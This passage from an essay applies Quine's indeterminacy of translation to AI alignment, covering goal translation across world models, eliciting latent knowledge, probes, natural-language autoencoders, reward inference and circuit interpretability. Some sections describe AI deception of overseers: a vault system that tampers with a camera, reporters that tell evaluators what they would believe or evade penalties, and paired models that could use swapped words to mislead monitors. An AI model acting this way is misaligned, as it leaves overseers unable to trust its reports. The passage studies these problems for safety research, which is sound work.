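Even a partial goal is enough to settle some of her choices. On both *G*₁ and *G*₂, duplication is no better than ordinary life and no worse than death. So she has no reason to use the machine if she is healthy, and nothing to lose by using it if she is certain to die. But suppose she is ill, and a treatment would cure her with probability 0.9 and otherwise kill her. The treatment is worth 0.9 on both goals, while the machine is worth 0 on *G*₁ and 1 on *G*₂. The treatment is therefore better on *G*₁ and the machine is better on *G*₂, and what she wanted before doesn't determine which she should choose.

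This seems the most believable account of someone whose dispositions waver, but it depends on which goals we include. A third goal, *G*₃, might match the others on ordinary life and death but give duplication a value of −1, so that she would rather die than leave a copy. *G*₃ also fits her past choices. If we include every goal that fits them, we can no longer advise her to use the machine even when she is certain to die. We can exclude *G*₃ only by appealing to what she would have said, or to some standard of simplicity or reasonableness, as we do when choosing among translation manuals.

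Suppose Nora takes the treatment or enters the machine, and gets used to thinking about survival in the way that fits her choice. When she remembers saying "I want to survive", she will translate her old words homophonically, as we all do. It will then seem to her that she had wanted this kind of survival all along.

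## Moving a goal into a new world model

Nora can think over what she wants survival to mean, but a machine that changes its world model needs a procedure for restating its goal. Peter de Blanc (2011) tried to find one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagined an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not include atoms, so the agent can't evaluate any plan until someone restates the goal.

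One could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a stand-in for those effects, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

### Maps that preserve predictions

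De Blanc worked with models that have a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. His bridge, φ, takes a state of the new model and returns a probability for each state of the old one. If *U*₀ is the old utility function, the utility of a new state *t* is an average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

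*U*₁(*t*) = Σ φ(*s* | *t*) × *U*₀(*s*)

To find φ, he also looked for a map ψ that leads from the old model back to the new one. (He called it φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse.) A good pair of maps preserves two kinds of prediction:

- Results of actions. Translate a new state into the old model with φ, predict what an action will do there, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly.
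- Observations. Translate a new state into the old model and see what the old model expects the agent to observe. This should be close to what the new model expects.

Both requirements also apply in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new. De Blanc measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. The procedure adds up the divergences and searches for the maps with the smallest total. It ignores the names of the states, and if the two models have the same structure, it should match them exactly.

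He tried the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. This was the best map from ten runs of a simple computer search:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | New utility |
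|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most of us would expect. If it had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give the fourth of the five places a utility of 1 and the middle place a utility of about ½. The ½ comes from the decision to average, since nothing in the old goal implied that the middle place was half as good.

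### Two bridges that fit equally well

In the corridor, repeatedly stepping right always leads to the right end, so no good map could swap the two ends. A smaller world may have nothing to prevent such a swap.

Suppose a machine controls a lamp in a sealed cupboard. It can press a button ("switch") or leave it alone ("stay"), and it observes nothing. Its old model has the states *on*, with utility 1, and *off*, with utility 0. Engineers then install a new model with two states labelled *p* and *q*. In both models, "stay" keeps the current state and "switch" changes it to the other one.

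| | Bridge 1 | Bridge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* translates as | *on* | *off* |
| *q* translates as | *off* | *on* |
| Utility of *p* | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of *q* | 0 | 1 |
| Best action in state *p* | stay | switch |

Both bridges preserve every prediction. Under bridge 2, for example, *p* translates as *off*, switching changes *off* to *on*, and *on* translates back as *q*. The new model also predicts that switching changes *p* to *q*. Both bridges therefore have zero total divergence, and they are equally long because each pairs two states with two states. Yet if the new model starts in *p*, the machine will leave the button alone under bridge 1 and press it under bridge 2. Averaging the bridges doesn't help, because *p* and *q* then both have a utility of ½ and the machine no longer prefers one state of the lamp to the other.

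The machine might use its earlier beliefs to choose between the bridges. If it was sure that the lamp was on, and the world is in *p* according to the new model, bridge 1 makes the old belief true and bridge 2 makes it false. Choosing bridge 1 for this reason would apply the principle of charity. De Blanc's procedure doesn't use such beliefs, since it compares only how the two models work. They also wouldn't help if the machine had no opinion about the lamp.

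An observation breaks the tie more reliably. Suppose the engineers put a light sensor in the cupboard. According to the old model, it reads "bright" with probability 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.1 when it is off. According to the new model, it reads "bright" with probability 0.9 in *p* and 0.1 in *q*. Bridge 1 fits exactly. Bridge 2 translates *p* as *off* and so predicts "bright" with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. The divergence for that state is:

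0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76

The divergence for *q* is the same, so the procedure chooses bridge 1. Even with a sensor that was right only 51% of the time, bridge 1 would have a slight advantage.

Observation sentences serve the same purpose in translation. But a sensor helps only with differences that affect its readings. Suppose the engineers later install a third model, which distinguishes a lit lamp from a torch pointed at the sensor. Both give the reading "bright", so its readings can't determine whether the machine's goal was to have the lamp on or just to have light in the cupboard.

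### Reporting what is there or what a person would say

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a problem of this kind in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A component called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor forecasts the misleading picture correctly, its internal model presumably represents the tampering.

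The engineers therefore train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" using the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do perfectly on those cases:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's model into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator checks those points for a diamond.
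- The human simulator looks at the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from watching it.

The reporters give different answers when the tampering is too clever for any person to notice, which is when the owner most needs a correct answer. If people mislabel training cases, the human simulator does better in training because it copies their mistakes.

The direct translator only has to define some human concepts in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. Which is simpler may depend on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues point out that the translator may have to grow as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, whereas the size of the simulator depends only on the human model.

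Suppose the human simulator needs 1,000 rules, and the translator needs 300 for each layer of physics between everyday concepts and the predictor's concepts. If the predictor's model is about molecules, two layers down, the translator needs 600 rules and is the simpler reporter. If the model is about fields, four layers down, the translator needs 1,200 rules, so a preference for simplicity would select the human simulator, which misses the theft. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the physics example very realistic, but they expect other mismatches between concepts to have the same effect.

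They also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The direct translator is like a dictionary for one predictor and would produce gibberish with another, while the human simulator needs only the video. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is connected to and giving nonsensical answers if it is the wrong one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar failure when engineers reward reporters for giving less predictable answers. A bad reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

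### What later work has found

Better feedback would not be enough to solve the problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may produce one that says what its evaluator would believe. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will say what the evaluator would believe.

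This theorem assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even when there are no unfamiliar concepts to translate. But the theorem doesn't cover methods that choose between equally capable agents using criteria such as simplicity or how the agents work inside.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to look for truth inside language models without labelled examples. They trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity, so that the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" answers to the same question added up to one. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can meet this requirement perfectly by sorting questions into any two groups. They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other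 half, and many probes learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was favourable. When the text instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of each review, the probes learned her opinion. Like the human simulator, these probes track what somebody thinks about the review.

Even when a probe finds the right feature, we can't tell from consistency which side of it is "true", just as we couldn't tell from anything in the sealed cupboard whether *p* was *on*. Burns and colleagues identified the "true" side by comparing the probe's output with known answers.

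Training probes on known answers gives better results. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. Their best probes recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful performance, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This is encouraging evidence that a bridge can carry over from easy questions to harder ones. But the researchers already knew the answers, so the result is weaker evidence about a model with concepts that people lack.

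More recent methods still tend to find whatever feature stands out most in the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only for easy questions. When they asked whether political statements were accurate, nearly every method's results matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

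If the desired concept does stand out, the results can be very good. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that reached 80% accuracy without labels on a task where people reached 60%. The same method failed when it had to choose the better of two poems and "better" secretly meant mentioning the sun.

A preference for simplicity may sometimes correct bad feedback. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that this happens when the intended behaviour is simple in terms of concepts the model already has. The correction fails when the errors in the feedback also follow a simple rule, such as "agree with the user". So what counts as simple depends on the model's existing concepts, much as the simpler translation of "dalu" depended on whether the translator spoke English or Upland.

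Harris and colleagues tried to remove such errors by telling a model, during training, how easily the user could sway its evaluator. When they tested the model, they told it that the user could not sway the evaluator at all. The model judged users' answers to one-digit sums and approved 22% of the wrong ones on average, compared with 48% after ordinary training. However, the method worked well in only six of nine training runs.

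### Translating a model's states into English

Some researchers instead use one language model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary English. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the describing model often draws on its own knowledge. The researchers taught a model invented facts about fictional people, then had it describe the activity of another model that had never learned them. The first model still gave the invented facts between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but none can have come from the other model's knowledge. A linguist makes the same kind of mistake if she attributes her own beliefs about electric charge to villagers who have never learned about it.

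Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes a language model's activations in English, and a second model checks the description by trying to reconstruct the activations from it. But Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct description. Suppose the first model used "safe" to mean stolen and "stolen" to mean safe, and the second model swapped them back. The reconstructions would be just as good, but the English would mislead a person reading it.

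This is close to Quine's argument about rival manuals, since conflicting readings of the same words can pass the check, but it doesn't seem to be the main problem in practice. Denamganaï asked an AI judge to pick out a true account of a conversation from several subtly false ones. With the English descriptions, the judge scored only 12% of the way from an uninformed score to a perfect one for one model, and about 25% for another. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100% of the way. Private codes between the paired models did not explain the poor results. A more likely explanation is that training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the activity, but never for ruling out a close but wrong alternative.

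### When choosing a bridge is a decision

The vault differs from Quine's cases because there is a fact about whether the diamond is there, so an engineer who trusts the simpler reporter can be mistaken. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain questions like this one, where a wrong answer is clearly wrong. They suggest that once people found the true correspondence between an AI's model and their own, it might "click into place". Quine could answer that a rival correspondence might seem just as right to someone who had found it first.

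In the lamp example without a sensor or any earlier beliefs, nothing in either model connects *on* with *p* instead of *q*. The two bridges are equally long when written as lists of pairs, but other ways of writing them can make one shorter. Suppose the computer stores *on* as 1, *off* as 0, *p* as 1 and *q* as 0. Bridge 1 is then "copy the digit", and bridge 2 is the slightly longer "subtract the digit from 1". If *p* were stored as 0 and *q* as 1, bridge 2 would be the shorter one. Choosing the shorter bridge would therefore make the goal depend on an arbitrary numbering of the states. On Quine's view, a programmer who chooses this way is deciding what the goal will be, not discovering a goal the machine already had.

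Choosing a bridge, which attaches a machine's old goal to its new world model, matters more than choosing a translation manual. The villagers will behave the same way whichever manual a linguist publishes, but a bridge becomes part of the machine and affects whether it presses the button. Reinterpreting a machine's goal and model together changes none of its choices. A bridge can change them because the new model already has its own connections to buttons and sensors.

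Convenience is therefore a poor reason for choosing a bridge. Quine's linguist loses little by using the simpler manual, but if the engineers choose a bridge for convenience, the owner of the lamp may get the opposite of what she wanted. The engineers can ask her what she wants, and her answer is a good reason to choose one bridge over the other, even though it doesn't reveal a hidden fact about the machine's old goal.

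If nobody is available to ask, the machine could keep both bridges and prefer one outcome to another only when both bridges rank it higher, as Nora could do with her two goals. The machine that heats a tank of water could keep the tank full, because average and total energy give the same answer while it is full, and wait for instructions before letting anyone drain it. This policy doesn't help with the lamp, because the two bridges always rank *p* and *q* in opposite orders.

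## Reading an AI's goals from its behaviour and its internals

Somebody wrote down the goals of the machines in the last section, but a language model contains no written statement of its goals. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until it gives the kinds of answers they want, and anyone who asks what goals it has acquired must infer them from its behaviour or its internals.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

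Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much we can learn about an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. They were thinking of machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent. They split an agent into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. The planner *p*, which contains all the agent's skill and biases, turns a reward function into a policy, which is a choice of action for every state.

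Suppose an observer knows an agent's whole policy π, including what it would do in situations that never arise, and looks for a planner *p* and a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function belongs to some such pair, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal.

Suppose a machine picks stones for a vault. When we offer it a diamond and a pebble, it takes the diamond in good light and the pebble in dim light. All these pairs fit:

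| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Diamonds (diamond 1, pebble 0) | It picks the higher reward in good light and the lower in dim light, where it confuses the stones. |
| No diamonds (diamond −1, pebble 0) | It picks the lower reward in good light and the higher in dim light. |
| Exactly what it takes (1 for that stone, 0 for the other) | It always picks the higher reward. |
| The opposite of what it takes (−1 for that stone, 0 for the other) | It always picks the lower reward. |
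| Nothing (0 for both stones) | It follows a fixed rule and ignores rewards. |

The third and fourth machines act alike because the action with the largest *R* is always the action with the smallest −*R*. Watching for longer would not settle what the machine wants, since the table already covers everything it would do. But anyone who wants to help the machine needs to know, because handing it the diamond in dim light helps it if it wants diamonds and thwarts it if it wants exactly what it takes.

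### Simplicity does not help

One might hope that the sensible pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing. Running a planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program for π need be only slightly longer than a program for any pair that fits. Given π, it takes only a few more lines to build the last three pairs in the table, which they call degenerate. If *c* is the most that either step adds, then for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits:

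*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *c* ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + 2*c*

The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. The "no diamonds" pair is not degenerate, but we can make it from the "diamonds" pair by reversing two signs, so the two are about equally simple.

These comparisons depend on the programming language, much as the simpler translation of "dalu" depended on whether the translator spoke English or Upland. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written as just "0". Their argument works in any language that can express the few extra steps briefly, as ordinary programming languages can.

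They also conjecture that the sensible pair for a human being is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each choice is bias, and people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The conjecture is plausible, but the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

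Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what agents want or how rational they are, because observation alone can't supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about which of their neighbours' actions were mistakes. The principles of charity and humanity are assumptions of this kind. Lewis requires that an agent's beliefs and desires give it good reasons for what it does, which rules out interpreting a machine as always picking what it wants least. The principle of humanity rules out attributing a basic desire for pebbles in dim light, because we can't make sense of that desire but know how easy it is to mistake a stone for something else in the dark. Sharing an assumption explains why we agree, as it does for the linguists who all choose "rabbit", but it doesn't make the assumption correct.

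I think the machine that minimises −*R* isn't really a rival, which rules out the fourth pair. Programmers often write code that minimises a cost, and nobody thinks such a program wants high costs. If wanting something is just tending to bring it about, this machine wants whatever *R* rewards. But we still can't tell from this whether the machine made a mistake in dim light, because there it tends to bring about pebbles.

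### What we can learn if the agent is rational

Suppose we grant that the agent always chooses the plan with the highest total reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied which differences between reward functions stay hidden even with unlimited data. Doubling every reward makes no difference to behaviour, for example. A less obvious change is potential shaping. We choose a number Φ(*s*) for each state, with 0 for any state that ends the task, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

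*R′*(*s*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount rate, the number by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose γ is ½ and a machine carries a diamond from a shop, along a road, to a vault. Let Φ be 4 for the road and 0 for the shop and the vault.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shop to road | 0 | 0 + 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Road to vault | 10 | 10 + 0 − 4 = 6 |
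| Road back to shop | 0 | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 |

The delivery is worth 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 with the original rewards and 2 + ½ × 6 = 5 with the shaped ones. Going out and coming straight back is worth 0 either way. The machine therefore behaves the same way with both sets of rewards, though the shaped rewards seem to show that it likes setting out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar result for agents that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. Expert behaviour in one environment leaves the shaping undetermined "regardless of how rich the data is".

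Researchers can still get a single answer by adding a condition that only one of the equivalent rewards meets, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. This makes the answer unique by convention, much as preferring the simpler translation manual does on Quine's view.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer for a given purpose. Someone who wants a second machine to make the same deliveries can use either column. The ambiguity is more of a problem in new circumstances. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that the data do not constrain rewards for events that never occur. If the road has never flooded, any reward for crossing a flooded road fits the data.

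Watching the agent in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, a learned reward will carry over to other environments, even when the data don't fully determine the reward. But this depends on knowing how the agent plans. Without that knowledge, we couldn't rule out that the stone-picking machine has a different bias in every room. The agent must also behave the same way when it knows it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this requirement as a reason to doubt that such results apply to language models.

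### From computation to beliefs and goals

Lewis's interpreter could use every physical fact about Karl. Nobody has all such facts about a human being, but developers come much closer to having them about an AI system. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes computational interpretation, which means working out a system's beliefs and goals from its algorithm, its internal states and the relevant facts about its environment. The long-term aim is a "thought log", which for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move will win with probability 0.8, and then the goal of making that move.

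Chalmers wants to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70 without having beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, and a log could record states like these.

He describes two principles for working out what an internal state represents. According to the information principle, the state represents what it reliably accompanies, perhaps during training. According to the use principle, what it represents depends on what the system does with it. Researchers have applied both to a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. They trained a probe to tell from the network's activity whether a square held a black piece. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square.

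Tests like this could settle part of the dispute about the stone-picking machine. If engineers swap two stored numbers and the machine starts taking pebbles in good light, it wasn't following a fixed rule that ignored rewards. Suppose they also find an internal signal that appears when the machine looks at a diamond in good light. If the same signal appears when it looks at a pebble in dim light, it has probably mistaken the pebble for a diamond.

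Chalmers acknowledges that current methods are far from producing a thought log. Researchers can train a probe to read the board position from a model that plays Othello because they know where the pieces are, but they have no list of a language model's goals to train a probe on. The reasoning that models write out is also often a false account of why they reached an answer.

### Believing and accepting

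Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't distinguish what a language model believes from what it merely accepts. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is honest, and argue from it consistently, without believing it. We could find out whether she believes it by seeing if she would lend him money. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what we merely accept varies with the practical stakes. A state that accompanies true sentences and affects a model's answers could be either belief or mere acceptance.

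Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a state counts as a belief only if it is mostly accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, occurs across many subjects and helps produce the model's output. Friedman and Duede describe an early probe for truth that failed on sentences containing "not". Later probes generalised better, but Goldstein and Levinstein still found it unclear whether models use what the probes detect.

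There is a similar disagreement about desires. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein stress that we have much less evidence about how language models behave than about how people do, but perfect access to the models' internals. Cappelen and Dever instead say that a system desires something if it has enough of the typical features of desiring it, such as acting to bring it about, attending to reasons for it and noticing information that bears on it. Friedman and Duede expect that checking for these features will require watching the model with different prompts, tools and conversation histories, and that even perfect access to its internals may not be enough.

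There is a good case against inferring a belief from one narrow test. But anyone with a complete copy of a network can run it in any situation, so complete access already includes access to its behaviour. The disagreement over behaviour and internals is therefore mostly about which researchers should examine first.

### Several explanations of one network

Even when researchers can inspect every part of a network, they may find more than one good explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every part of it. They found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that could each do the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations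 in terms of logical steps such as "and" and "or".

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron outputs the average of two inputs.

| Inputs | Output | Read as 1 if above ¼ | Read as 1 if above ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "or" with the lower threshold and "and" with the higher one, and both readings fit all the numbers. One could reply that the neuron really computes an average, which both readings roughly summarise. That is a good answer here, but accepting it means giving up on finding the one logical step that the neuron performs.

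Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks, and fewer when a network had to learn several tasks at once. Even when they preferred the smallest circuit, more than one remained. They suggest that having several explanations may not matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network, which is close to Quine's practical standard for a translation manual.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each scored 100% with all connections outside it switched off. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections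 across both. When the researchers collected 20 circuits, only 11 of 7,382 connections appeared in all of them.

These circuits differ from rival translation manuals in that both are in the network, and a description of one doesn't contradict a description of the other. The descriptions conflict only if someone claims that one circuit is the only mechanism. The overlap between circuits also depends on how much they have to explain. With a different search method, the smallest overlap between two circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full model's predictions about every possible next word.

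Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, came closer to Quine's problem. Researchers often test whether a network carries out an algorithm by looking for a map from the network's states to the algorithm's. They change a state in the network, make the matching change in the algorithm and check that the outputs still agree. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any network that solves a task passes this test for any algorithm that solves it.

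They then tried the name task on language models with random weights instead of trained ones. These models couldn't do the task at all, yet a sufficiently complicated map matched them to the algorithm with 100% accuracy. Linear maps that just rotate or reflect the network's activity came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

The map must have supplied the knowledge that it attributed to the random models. A complicated map can do this, which is a better reason than convenience for wanting a simple one. A linguist could make a similar mistake with a manual so elaborate that it translated any noise into physics. But more than one map may still pass a limit on complexity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set that limit. Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always.

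### Does complete access answer Quine?

A developer can read every number in a network, replay any situation and change any part, and doing so excludes some interpretations. But Quine held that even the whole truth about nature would leave the choice between translation manuals open, and a network is a part of nature that we can describe completely. For example, two people can agree about every number in the averaging neuron and still disagree about whether to call it "and" or "or".

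Complete access to a machine's internals does not show whether a state is about rabbits or rabbit stages, since any state that accompanies rabbits also accompanies their stages. The computation alone also cannot rule out Lewis's swap, on which the vault machine expects fakes and wants them. The machine's history might rule it out, because if its developers trained it with real diamonds, the information principle implies that the state is about diamonds. This gives an owner good reason to be reassured. But the principle comes from a theory of representation that we bring to the network, and Chalmers agrees that nobody has a complete theory of that kind. Quine could accept every fact about the training and still ask what makes this principle the right one.

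### Systems that do not think like us

Some image classifiers have learned to detect snow instead of wolves, because every wolf in their training photographs stood in snow. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares this to the problem of what "gavagai" refers to.

| Picture | Classifier says "wolf" | If "wolf" means wolf | If "wolf" means snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wolf in snow | yes | right | right |
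| A husky in snow | yes | wrong | right |
| A wolf on grass | no | wrong | right |

The principle of charity, in its simplest form, favours translating the classifier's output as "snow", because that makes the classifier right every time. The classifier would still fail a farmer who bought it to protect sheep. The same principle would count almost any faulty machine as correct, because we can usually describe a fault as success at some other task.

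The principle of humanity probably favours "wolf", because a person who saw the same photographs would have noticed the animals. But the classifier didn't learn as a person would, and someone who expected it to make human mistakes wouldn't predict that it would miss a wolf on grass. Grandy recommended the principle because it helps us predict what people will do, so this failure counts against using it for a system so unlike us. Williams's standard, which goes by what the subject's evidence supports, doesn't require the subject to be like us. But it doesn't settle this case either, since the training photographs fit both readings equally well.

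Lewis's constraints are also somewhat weaker when applied to a machine. His version of charity requires us to assume that the system reasons and values things as we do, and we can't assume that here. A language model that learned by predicting text need not be trying to speak truly, so what it says may not show what it believes. The requirement that its beliefs and desires make sense of its actions still applies. Chalmers relies on a version of this requirement when he says that a system which wants something will, at least roughly, do what it believes will bring it about. Armstrong and Mindermann's results show that this requirement settles little without further assumptions about which errors the system makes.

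Lewis later suggested that we interpret an individual by its kind. This may be more useful here, since developers can study many copies of a model, or a whole family of models trained in the same way. They may still find it hard to put what they learn into words. Chalmers allows that a system could have beliefs that none of our sentences express, and that a thought log might need new notation to record them.
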